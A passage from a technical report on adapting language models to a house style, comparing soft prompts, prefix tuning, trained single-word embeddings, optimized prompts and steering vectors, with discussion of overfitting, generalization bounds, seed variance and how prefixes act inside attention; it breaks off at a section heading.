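A soft prompt can start from the examples themselves. Lu and colleagues take a prompt containing the examples and use the embedding of each token as a starting vector, so the model initially behaves exactly as it would with the examples in its context. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors. A second version trains a prefix instead, starting from the keys and values that the model computes for the examples.

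Because the vectors initially contain the answers, the model could predict the output of an example by copying it from the prompt. Lu and colleagues therefore hide each example's vectors while training on that example. They also drop a few vectors at random at each step. With both precautions, the prefix version scored 43.7% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Without either, it scored 40.2%, below the 41.2% the model reached with the unchanged examples.

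The next table gives accuracy on MMLU and three other benchmarks. The language tasks and MMLU had 16 examples per task, the reasoning tasks had ten, and the grid puzzles usually had fewer than four. Each benchmark used a different model. The language tasks used GPT-2, and the others used models with between one and eight billion parameters.

| Method | Language tasks | MMLU | Reasoning tasks | Grid puzzles |
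|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, unchanged | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Soft prompt, 32 vectors from random tokens | 41.4 | 39.2 | 50.8 | 12.0 |
| Soft prompt, as long as the examples, from random tokens | 38.8 | 37.3 | 47.5 | 14.5 |
| Soft prompt started from the examples | 43.2 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Prefix, 32 positions from random tokens | 42.0 | 39.9 | 52.7 | 9.3 |
| Prefix started from the examples | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |

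Ostermann and colleagues say that prompt and prefix tuning generalize competitively when data are scarce. The table only partly supports this. A soft prompt started from random tokens did worse than the unchanged examples on MMLU and the grid puzzles, and barely better on the reasoning tasks. With five larger models on the reasoning tasks, the 32-position prefix always scored below the unchanged examples, by 5.4 to 14.3 points. Starting from the examples instead raised scores to 3.2 to 6.1 points above the unchanged examples. The number of vectors alone can't explain this gain, because soft prompts of the same length did far worse when they started from random tokens.

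The method also made better use of additional examples. When the number of examples increased from 25 to 100 on eight reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.5% with an unchanged prompt, but rose from 54.9% to 62.6% with the prefix version after 40 passes through the data. However, these tasks have short, correct answers, unlike writing in a house style.

Starting from the examples also makes the prompt long. The editor's 120 paragraphs would become 12,000 vectors, or about 94 MiB, and the model would have to attend to all of them on every call. Training also takes a lot of computation, because the model must process the changed vectors again at each step. The prefix version avoids this by training the keys and values directly, so its computation per example grows linearly with the number of examples instead of quadratically. On MMLU, the prefix version took 9 seconds per task, compared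 with 33 for the soft prompt.

### Training a single new word

A soft prompt can also be as short as one vector inside an ordinary sentence, like the new words that Hewitt and colleagues trained for Gemma. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) had earlier proposed this method, which leaves the model's output unchanged whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues tested seven concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT. For each concept, they took 700 varied questions and had a stronger model answer each one three times in the desired manner, which gave 2,100 training instances. Each question ended with a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" was the new word. They initialized the new word's embedding as a copy of a neutral word's embedding, either "accurate" or "single".

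The loss compares each target output $y^+$ with the model's default answer $y^-$. Let $r(y)$ be the change in an output's log-probability relative to the original model:

$$r(y) = \log p_\phi(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x)$$

With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta\, r(y^+)\big)$$

The first term falls as the target output gains on the default answer. The second keeps the target output itself from becoming less probable. Take $\beta = 0.2$, the value that Park and colleagues used, and suppose training raises the target's log-probability by 5 and lowers the default's by 10. The loss is then $0.05 + 0.31 = 0.36$. If the two fall by 5 and 20 instead, the difference between them is still 15, so the first term stays at 0.05, but the second rises to 1.31. (Hewitt and colleagues print a plus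 sign before the original model's part of the first term. The formula here follows Park and colleagues, who subtract it.)

An editor can use this loss without any extra writing, since the model can produce a default paragraph from each set of notes.

The average of 92% of the gap closed, mentioned earlier, comes from 100 new questions. For five of the concepts, Hewitt and colleagues also tried a prompt with ten examples, each containing an accepted and a rejected answer. The table gives the gap closed:

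| Concept | New word, Gemma | Ten examples, Gemma | Ten examples, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | – | – |
| Short answers | 105% | – | – |
| Single sentence | 98% | 71% | 90% |
| Overuse of "like" | 103% | 13% | 83% |
| Flattery | 103% | 30% | 107% |
| Refusal | 95% | 67% | 109% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 49% | 40% |

The ten-example prompt averaged 46% on Gemma and 86% on Gemini-2.5-Pro, so the examples contained enough information for a stronger model to learn most of the concepts. Gemma needed training to learn as much from them. But the comparison between training and prompting is unequal, because the new word had 2,100 training instances and the prompt had ten examples. A many-shot prompt might have narrowed the difference, but it could not have included all of that data, since Gemma's default answers averaged nearly 800 words and 2,100 of them would total more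 than 1.6 million words.

For the long-answer concept, a word closed only 36% of the gap between the default answers and the examples. The default answers averaged 778 words and the examples about 1,510, so this works out to answers of about 1,040 words.

A word trained in one sentence may also work less well in another. For five of the concepts, words trained with a single phrasing closed 101% of the gap when tested with that phrasing, but 75% when tested with others. Training with several phrasings, some of them negated, raised the result on other phrasings to 96%. Those runs also had about ten times as many training steps, which may account for some of the improvement.

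Park and colleagues repeated the method on Mistral 7B with 1,030 examples per concept. The word they trained for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, about the same as the 94.8% closed by the written instruction behind the examples. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%, so a good description, when one exists, can still be the better prompt.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained words for five concepts from AxBench. Here the training answers came from Gemma itself, prompted with a written description of the concept. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored responses from 0 to 2 on the concept, fluency and how well they followed the instruction, and combined the three into one score:

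| Concept | No concept in prompt | Written description | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and places | 0.40 | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Forms of "write" | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| Payments and salaries | 0.12 | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| Streams and streaming | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Images and their data types | 0.00 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

For four of the five concepts, one vector did nearly as well as a full description or slightly better. On payments, the responses contained the concept but followed the instruction less well. Gemma could already produce answers like the training examples, because it had written those examples from a prompt. It may not be able to produce paragraphs like an editor's.

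### A target without a usable description

Nearly all of these concepts had an English description, and the training data came from that description. The flattery examples, for instance, came from a request to flatter the user as much as possible. The experiments therefore test whether a vector can learn a concept from examples, but not one that nobody could describe.

The target that comes closest is the one from the start of this report, answers that Gemini finds more probable than a reference answer. An answer counted only if its average log-probability per byte was at least 0.03 higher. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, for short answers, answers with many numbers, and these more probable answers. They weighted the examples that had only the last property ten times as heavily, because in an earlier trial its loss had barely fallen. The competing prompt contained five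 examples of whatever combination they requested. The table shows the share of responses with each property:

| Requested | Method | Short | Many numbers | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More probable | Five examples | 47.3% | 26.4% | 28.1% |
| More probable | New word | 62.8% | 28.7% | 66.7% |
| Short | Five examples | 92.2% | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Short | New word | 73.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
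| All three | Five examples | 40.3% | 86.8% | 24.2% |
| All three | New words | 38.8% | 46.5% | 67.2% |

Five examples conveyed brevity but mostly failed to convey what makes an answer more probable. The trained word more than doubled the success rate.

However, some of this success may come from shorter answers. The word for short answers made 72.2% of responses more probable, a higher share than the word trained to make them more probable. A plain request to be brief might therefore have much of the same effect. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the word trained for probability does more than shorten answers. When they asked for answers that were both more probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, yet 24.4% were more probable, compared with 10.9% for the five-example prompt. But only 76.7% of their answers had many numbers, compared with 96.1% for the prompt, and this confounds the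 comparison because answers with many numbers tended to be less probable. The last two rows of the table have the same problem, since the new words gave far fewer answers with many numbers.

An editor with a trained soft prompt can check for such shortcuts by comparing its output with the output from a few plain requests, such as "Use shorter sentences." If readers find the paragraphs written with that request just as close to the house style, the soft prompt has probably captured little beyond sentence length.

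## Overfitting and instability when examples are few

With only a few dozen examples, a prompt or vector can gain points that don't carry over to new paragraphs at all, unlike those gained from a shortcut such as writing shorter sentences. It may repeat phrases or subject matter from the fitting examples, or its score may be due to luck. Detecting these failures requires testing the result on examples not used in the search.

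### The best of many candidates

The effect of luck is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a search produces 50 prompts that each succeed on 70% of inputs, and scores each one on 20 examples. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7\cdot 0.3/20}\approx 0.10$. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 50 will be about 91% on average, by an exact binomial calculation. The prompt with that score still succeeds on only 70% of new inputs.

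Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true success rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same approximation gives these averages for the winner:

| Selection examples | Apparent success | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 75% |
| 80 | 86% | 78% |
| 320 | 83% | 80% |

A larger selection set makes the selection score more accurate and leads to a better prompt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports both effects for MIPROv2 on TREC, a question-classification task with 50 labels. With 16 selection examples, the chosen prompt gained 5.8 points on held-out questions, and its selection score overstated the gain by 5.5 points. With a larger selection set and the same proposed instructions, the held-out gain was 11.4 points and the overstatement was 0.7. In three of the ten runs with 16 examples, between six and nine candidates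 tied for first, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them, the unmodified starting prompt.

The gain from an optimized prompt often shrinks only moderately between the examples used to select it and the test examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test. However, of the 12 prompts that raised the validation score, three slightly lowered the test score.

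In one experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), using validation examples to choose among five revisions improved the results, but testing a single revision and rejecting it if it scored worse made no significant difference. Most of the benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from rejecting harmful revisions. Testing more revisions also increases selection bias.

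### A bound over every possible prompt

A search that could return any string has far more than 50 candidates. Learning theory can limit how misleading its score is, even in the worst case. For one prompt fixed in advance, let $\hat r$ be its error rate on $n$ independent examples and $R$ its true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$P(|\hat r - R| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

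There are $|\mathcal V|^k$ prompts of $k$ tokens. The chance that at least one of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of their individual chances, $2|\mathcal V|^k e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln|\mathcal V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt's true error is within $\varepsilon$ of its measured error, including the one the search returns. For ten-token prompts, a vocabulary of 50,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.75 at $n=100$ and 0.075 at $n=10{,}000$. With 100 examples, a prompt with a perfect score could still fail on about three quarters of new inputs without violating the bound. The bound applies only to scores between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier accepts a paragraph, so it doesn't cover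 the negative log-likelihood.

Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, tighten the bound with a language model. The derivation above gives every prompt an equal share of $\delta$, but the shares only have to add up to $\delta$. Prompt $\rho$ can receive the share $\delta P(\rho)$, where $P$ is any distribution over prompts chosen before anyone looks at the examples. This replaces $k\ln|\mathcal V|$ with $-\ln P(\rho)$:

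$$\varepsilon(\rho) = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(\rho) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If $P$ comes from a language model, a fluent prompt has a higher probability, which makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. A ten-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 has $-\ln P \approx 30$, which lowers $\varepsilon$ from 0.75 to 0.41 at $n = 100$. RLPrompt's unconstrained prompts have an average perplexity of 254,000, and ten tokens at that perplexity raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.80. Akinwande and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares what was learned with a prior fixed beforehand. For a single chosen prompt, this bound differs from the formula for $\varepsilon$ only in the smaller terms.

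Their experiments searched for prompts that CLIP could use to classify images. On the full training set of CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, one search found a prompt with 2.3% training error and 2.8% test error. The equal-shares bound on the test error was 12.8%, and the language-model bound was 6.3%. With only 20 images per category, the training error was 2.0% but the test error rose to 13.8%. The equal-shares bound exceeded 100%, which made it uninformative, and the language-model bound was 63.4%.

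A method can still generalize well when its bound is useless. With the same 20 images per category, an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features had a test error of only 3.8%, although its bound was far above 100%. Likewise, a useless bound for a soft prompt doesn't show that the prompt overfits. A single soft token of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take $2^{65{,}536}$ values, for which the first formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 15$ at $n=100$. The bound is no tighter for a trained steering vector of that size. A mean-difference vector can have a much tighter bound because it is computed directly from the examples, without a search. If a person computes the vector from the fitting examples and then chooses among fourteen strengths on 40 separate selection examples, the bound has to cover only fourteen candidates, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.28.

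In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) fitted prompts for detecting hate speech to between 150 and 300 comments, about as many examples as the editor has. They made the prior more informative by first showing the language model a sentence about the task, which made "Is this hate speech?" a probable prompt. The bound on its error was 46.8%, still well above its test error of 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone found a long definition of hate speech with the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%, almost the same as the 14.5% of a simple handwritten question. The confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the more probable prompt generalizes better.

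When examples define the target behavior, nobody can write an equally informative sentence about the task. Madras and colleagues also propose using some of the examples to shape the prior instead, but those examples then no longer count toward $n$.

### GEPA and SkillOpt on two models

Giummarra and colleagues obtained their mathematics gains with GEPA in a larger comparison, published in October 2026, that also included SkillOpt. SkillOpt edits a page of advice (a "skill") that the model reads with its prompt, and accepts an edit only if it raises the selection score. The table gives scores on 500 held-out HotpotQA questions and 250 held-out MATH-500 problems. The HotpotQA score measures word overlap with the reference answer.

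| Task and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |

After correction for the eight comparisons between an optimizer and the one-line prompt, the only significant differences were GEPA's two gains on MATH-500 and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA.

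Giummarra and colleagues also checked their formula for gains from luck with a simulation. They took the difference between the winner's score and the starting score on each selection example, subtracted the average so that no true gain remained, and flipped signs at random to create imaginary candidates. The gain of the best imaginary candidate estimated the gain from luck alone. For SkillOpt with DeepSeek on MATH-500, which made 20 attempts on 50 selection examples, the median gain from luck was 6.2 points. The real gain was 6.0 points on the selection examples and only 0.4 on the test. An editor can run this simulation on any search that saves scores for each example.

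A large gain on the selection examples can also fail to carry over to the test. SkillOpt raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection examples but lowered its test score by 3.2 points. The starting score of 0.620 was far below the one-line prompt's 0.822 on the test questions, so the accepted edit may have fixed a problem that was rare in the test.

Among generally useful advice, the SkillOpt page for MATH-500 also contained a fact about regular octahedra and a special case for right triangles with sides 8, 15 and 17, both evidently memorized from particular training problems. Such details help only on new problems that happen to need them. On HotpotQA, an edit added an instruction for DeepSeek to include qualifying phrases in its answers. This matched the reference answers for a few selection questions, but on the test it came with longer answers and lower scores.

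Even GEPA's successful prompt improved DeepSeek's ability to finish within its token budget and format its answers, not its mathematics in general. With the prompt, DeepSeek correctly answered 18 problems that it had previously got wrong, and got four wrong that it had previously answered correctly. In 12 of the 18, it had earlier run out of tokens before giving a final answer. In the other six, its earlier answer was equivalent to the correct one but in a format that the scorer rejected. The gain is real under the benchmark's rules, and it carried over to new problems because they have the same rules. Similarly, a prompt optimized for a house style could get paragraphs accepted because they have the right length. Reading the outputs whose scores changed is a good way to check for this.

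Giummarra and colleagues caution that running one search per combination can show that the resulting prompt works on new problems, but not that another search would find one as good. They repeated the whole procedure for Qwen, and three of the four searches produced a different prompt. GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was 4.8 points in the first run and 7.6 in the second. Both runs used the same test problems, but many more calls failed in the first, so the difference in gain doesn't come from the search alone.

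### Results that change with the seed

A search makes random choices, such as which examples to draw for a minibatch, and a number called the seed determines them. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) ran GEPA without merging on up to three seeds per task. The standard deviation of the test score ranged from 0.8 points, for GPT-4.1 Mini on IFBench, to 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B on a question-answering task. On HotpotQA, it was 4.0 points for both models. With a standard deviation of 4.0, the difference between two single runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so a gap of a few points between methods could easily come from the seed.

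Large failures may also depend on the seed. In the same study, some settings with merging did very badly with Qwen3-8B on the first seed. The settings rerun on two other seeds came within a few points of GEPA without merging.

Small data sets make overfitting and instability worse. *MAGE* (2026) tested optimizers with 30 training examples, 50 test examples and five seeds. After MIPROv2 optimized a program, its score fell from 71.1% to 68.9%, and the standard deviation rose from 8.3 to 11.3 points. An unoptimized, fixed prompt scored 70.0% and varied by only 2.5 points.

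Results from the other methods vary for different reasons. Many-shot results depend on which examples the prompt contains and their order. Soft-prompt results depend on the starting vectors, which made a 16-point difference in the ten-example experiment with Llama 3-8B. Reporting only the best of several seeds would reintroduce selection bias, since each seed is another candidate.

A new model version is a bigger change than a new seed. Some hard prompts, including some unreadable ones, keep working on other models, but a particular prompt may not. Soft prompts and steering vectors depend even more on the model, because their effect is determined by the weights that process them. If a developer retrains the model, an old vector may have a weaker or different effect, possibly without any visible error. The new version also has to be tested without the prompt or vector, since a lower score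 with the old prompt could mean that the new version is worse at the task.

### High scores without variety

An optimized prompt can also generalize well by the score used to optimize it but fail to reproduce the target's variety. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B's play in a family of games based on tic-tac-toe. Against an opponent that picks at random among the squares that belong to the most winning lines, 96 of 200 games (48%) were distinct before optimization, compared with 6 of 200 (3%) with GEPA's best prompt. Against a perfect opponent, the optimized prompt led to only two distinct games out of 200.

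Better play can't explain why nearly all the variety disappeared. It does rule out some moves, but the model became only modestly stronger and was still weaker than a player that looks only one move ahead.

This narrowing may not matter if the goal is to win, but it matters a great deal when the examples show a distribution of behavior. Suppose a magazine opens 60% of its paragraphs with a statement and 40% with a question, and a judge accepts 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second. A prompt that matches the magazine's proportions scores $0.6\cdot 0.9 + 0.4\cdot 0.8 = 0.86$. A prompt that always opens with a statement scores 0.90, so a search would select it. The negative log-likelihood would penalize this narrowing, as it does the wrong endorsement rate in the earlier example.

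An editor can notice the problem by comparing a set of generated paragraphs with an equal number of real ones, for instance by counting the different openings in each set, but would miss it by reading the paragraphs one at a time.

### Steering vectors from small samples

Steering needs the same tests. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviors, each defined by questions with two possible answers. They used 250 training examples per behavior and tested the vectors on 500 other questions with Llama-2-7B-chat, measuring how much each vector increased the model's preference for the target answer. The average effect was positive, but the vector reduced that preference on about a third of the questions. They call these questions anti-steerable, and the share of them ranged from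 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

Researchers can check before steering whether a vector is likely to work poorly. Braun and colleagues found that when the activation differences of the individual training examples pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, the vector had a larger effect and fewer inputs were anti-steerable. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When the differences point in many directions, one fixed vector can't represent the behavior well, however many examples are averaged.

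Agreement also affects how many examples the average needs. Suppose that the differences all have the same length, that each has an average cosine of $m$ with the true mean direction, and that their deviations from it are independent. The cosine between the average of $n$ differences and the true direction is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-m^2)/(m^2 n)}}$$

| Agreement $m$ | 10 examples | 30 examples | 150 examples |
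|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

This fits the results of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) on the same 36 behaviors, where vectors for the more steerable behaviors needed fewer examples to reach a stable direction. For most behaviors, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector from 500. These similarities are somewhat inflated because the 150 pairs were drawn from the same 500.

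Small samples also inflate the cosine used as a warning sign, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. Ten differences of equal length at right angles to one another have nothing in common, yet each would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.32$ with their average. The editor can avoid this by comparing each difference with the average of the others.

A stable vector may not be the only one that works, and it may not work at all. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same examples with seven prompt formats. The vectors performed similarly even though some pairs had cosines as low as 0.07, so a check across seeds should compare the model's outputs as well as the vectors. With enough examples, the average vector for an unsteerable behavior will also become stable, but adding it won't help.

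The distance between positive and negative activations is a poorer guide to steering success. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found practically no correlation (−0.045) between the two across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' findings, since the average difference can be large even when the differences for individual examples point in different directions. The results may also differ because Bas and Novak judged free text instead of choices between two answers. For a vegan persona, they found that vectors from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed, so an editor who adds examples should tune $\alpha$ again.

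The choice of examples to average can matter as well as their number. *Genesis Steering* (2026) ranked candidate examples by signs that the model had seen them in training. For Tülu-3-8B, a vector from 128 selected examples of each kind steered better than vectors from random subsets of the same size.

For a house style, the equivalent of an anti-steerable input is a held-out paragraph that the vector makes less probable. The editor can also count the held-out paragraphs that each candidate prompt makes less probable.

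### A checking procedure

With 200 paragraphs, the editor could test any of the five routes as follows.

1. Sort the paragraphs by subject and set aside 40 on subjects that occur nowhere else in the file. Keep near-duplicates together. These 40 are the final test.
2. Divide the other 160 into four parts of 40, again by subject. Use three parts for fitting and selection and the fourth for testing, then rotate until each part has served as the test. Choose the strength, prompt length and stopping point anew in every round, using only that round's three parts. This is a nested split, and it prevents the test part from influencing any choice.
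3. Repeat each round with three seeds. For a many-shot prompt, the seed changes the examples and their order. For a steering vector, it changes which examples enter the average. Report the mean and spread of all 12 runs, not the best one.
4. In every run, test the unmodified model and a plain request such as "Use shorter sentences" on the same inputs. Count how many inputs got worse, and compare the variety of the outputs with that of real paragraphs.
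5. Search the outputs for runs of about eight words that also occur in the fitting paragraphs. Do the same with paragraphs the method never saw, because a magazine may have stock phrases that belong to its style. If the prompt is readable, search it for copied passages too, as *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* does.
6. Choose one method from these results, fit it once more on the 160 paragraphs, and score it once on the final 40. Repeat the comparison with the unmodified model whenever the model version changes, and treat these 40 as selection examples from the moment their scores lead to a change.

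Testing on new subjects is the best way to tell whether a method has learned manner or topic. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* used 500 test tasks on 254 topics absent from the search. The optimized prompts raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 selection tasks. The paper attributes the difference to choosing the winning prompt on so few tasks with a noisy judge, not to memorization. The editor can further separate these two explanations by also holding out a few paragraphs on familiar subjects. If the gain is large on those paragraphs but disappears on new subjects, the method has probably learned the topic.

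The procedure is slow for some methods. GEPA took Giummarra and colleagues 6 to 13 hours per search on their own computers, so 12 searches would take roughly three to seven days, while 12 mean-difference vectors need only a few passes over the examples. The final test is also imprecise. If the score differences between two methods have a standard deviation of 0.2 across paragraphs, the average over 40 paragraphs has a standard error of about 0.03, or 3 points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of ten points but not one of three.

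## Where prompting ends and steering begins

The checking procedure treats all five routes alike because it uses only the text the model writes. The routes differ inside the model, and the soft prompt is the hardest to classify. It enters the model where a prompt does, but it consists of vectors learned by gradient descent, like a trained steering vector. Whether it counts as a prompt or an intervention on activations depends on which of four criteria one applies.

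### Four criteria

1. *Is the input real text?* A hard prompt is, and a soft prompt generally isn't.
2. *Which layer does the method change?* Hard and soft prompts change only the input to the first layer, prefix tuning acts at every layer, and steering usually changes one layer near the middle.
3. *Does the method add positions or alter existing ones?* Prompts and prefixes add positions and leave the user's own tokens in place. Steering overwrites activations at positions that are already there.
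4. *Does the change happen once or at every generated token?* A prompt enters once, whereas steering usually adds its vector again at each new token.

| Method | Real text | Layer changed | Positions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | yes | input | added | once |
| Soft prompt | no | input | added | once |
| Prefix tuning | no | every layer | added | once |
| Steering vector, as usually applied | no | one or a few | altered | every token |

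A soft prompt differs from a hard prompt on one criterion and from ordinary steering on three, so by a simple count it is a prompt. But this count treats all the criteria as equally important, and some of the differences have much larger effects than others. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) describe a hierarchy in which every hard prompt is also a soft prompt, and every soft prompt is also a prefix, since the prefix at each layer can be set to whatever the model would have computed there. Neither relationship holds in reverse. Steering is outside this hierarchy because it adds no positions.

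### What a prefix does within one layer

A prefix influences later tokens only through attention, which each layer computes in several parallel parts called *heads*. In each head, the attending position has a query vector $q$, and each position $j$ it attends to has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Position $j$ gets a raw weight $a_j = \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The head outputs the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by the $a_j$.

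Now put a prefix in front of the content. Let $A_c$ and $A_p$ be the total raw weights of the content and the prefix, and let $o_c$ and $o_p$ be the weighted averages of their values. Then

$$\text{output} = \frac{A_c\,o_c + A_p\,o_p}{A_c + A_p} = (1-\lambda)\,o_c + \lambda\,o_p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{A_p}{A_c + A_p}$$

He, Zhou and colleagues (2021) derived this form in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. The share of attention that goes to the prefix, $\lambda$, depends on the query, so it varies from token to token.

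Suppose the content has two positions with values 2 and 4, each with a raw weight of 1. The output is 3. Adding a prefix position with weight 2 and value 10 makes $\lambda = 2/4$, and the output becomes $0.5\cdot 3 + 0.5\cdot 10 = 6.5$. Each content position now receives a quarter of the attention instead of half. The two shares are still equal, and no prefix can make this head give more attention to the 4 than to the 2.

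The formula is equivalent to $o_c + \lambda(o_p - o_c)$, which looks much like steering. With a single prefix position, $o_p$ is one fixed vector, so the prefix pulls every token's output toward the same point. A steering vector instead adds the same vector to every activation. In the example, the prefix raises an output of 3 by 3.5, but it would raise an output of 8 by only 1 and lower an output of 12.

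A steering vector can also be turned off by setting $\alpha = 0$, while a prefix has no such setting because its raw weight is always above zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes prefix tuning as an extension of the network that doesn't start from the pretrained model.

With a longer prefix, $o_p$ can differ between tokens, but it is always a mixture of the prefix's value vectors. For a 20-position prefix and heads of size 128, $o_p$ can vary in at most 20 of the 128 dimensions. In practice it may vary much less. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, so even a long prefix acted much like a single vector.

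They suggest that each prefix vector has two conflicting functions, since its key has to attract attention and its value has to set the direction. This explanation fits their version of prefix tuning, in which the model computes both the key and the value from one trained vector. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) defines the method the same way. He et al. describe a version that trains keys and values separately, which should largely remove the conflict.

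### Which tasks a prefix can teach

If a prefix can't change how a head divides its attention among the content, it should fail at tasks that need a new division. Petrov and colleagues tested this by training a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Training all of its weights to sort in descending order then gave 85% accuracy, while training a prefix gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse this.

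A prefix did much better when the model already had the skill. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to do, so it was right about a quarter of the time on each. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a prefix also taught a combination of two of them, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. The number of trained parameters can't explain this failure, because in a four-layer version, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task with the same number as a prefix that stayed at 0%.

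*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives similar evidence from an experiment on GPT-2, which compared prefix tuning with small classifiers trained on the model's activations. Prefix tuning did best on the pretrained model and worst on a copy with random weights, where it barely beat always guessing the most common label. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar limit from theory. If a model predicts by Bayes' rule over the tasks it was trained on, a prompt is evidence about which task it faces, and some target tasks then require changing the weights. Their argument applies most directly to hard prompts, because soft prompt vectors could not have appeared in the model's training data.

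Other theoretical results seem to contradict these limits, but they depend on specially chosen weights. Petrov and colleagues also construct a transformer in which one soft token can select any mapping from an input token to an output token, because they chose the weights so that the soft token serves as a lookup table. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) objects that training may never produce the weights needed by later proofs that prompts can approximate any function in a broad class.

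Depth is a more serious complication. The division of attention among content positions is fixed only within the layer where the prefix acts. That layer's shifted outputs are the next layer's inputs, so they can change the division there. Suppose two content positions have outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the position attending to them has $(1, 0)$, and the next layer scores each pair by the dot product. The scores are 1 and 0, so the first content position gets more attention. Now let a prefix move every output halfway toward $(0, 3)$. The content positions become $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the attending position becomes $(0.5, 1.5)$. The scores are now 2.5 and 3, so the second content position gets more attention.

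Even so, some limits remain. If $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the activations at two positions and the matrix $H$ combines the layer's query and key weights, the attention score is proportional to $t_i^{\top} H t_j$. Weight training can change $H$. A prefix in the layer below can only rescale this term and add others that depend on at most one of the two positions' activations. The same is true of steering, because adding $\alpha v$ to both activations gives

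$$(t_i+\alpha v)^{\top}H(t_j+\alpha v) = t_i^{\top}Ht_j + \alpha\,t_i^{\top}Hv + \alpha\,v^{\top}Ht_j + \alpha^2 v^{\top}Hv$$

Methods that change the activations directly still have the main limit of prefixes. It is unclear whether that limit matters for a house style. Petrov and colleagues worked mostly with toy problems and leave open how far their results apply to large models. A model trained on millions of documents probably already has most of the skills that a magazine's style combines, and a prefix or a steering vector would then only need to select them.

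### Writing a prompt as a steering intervention

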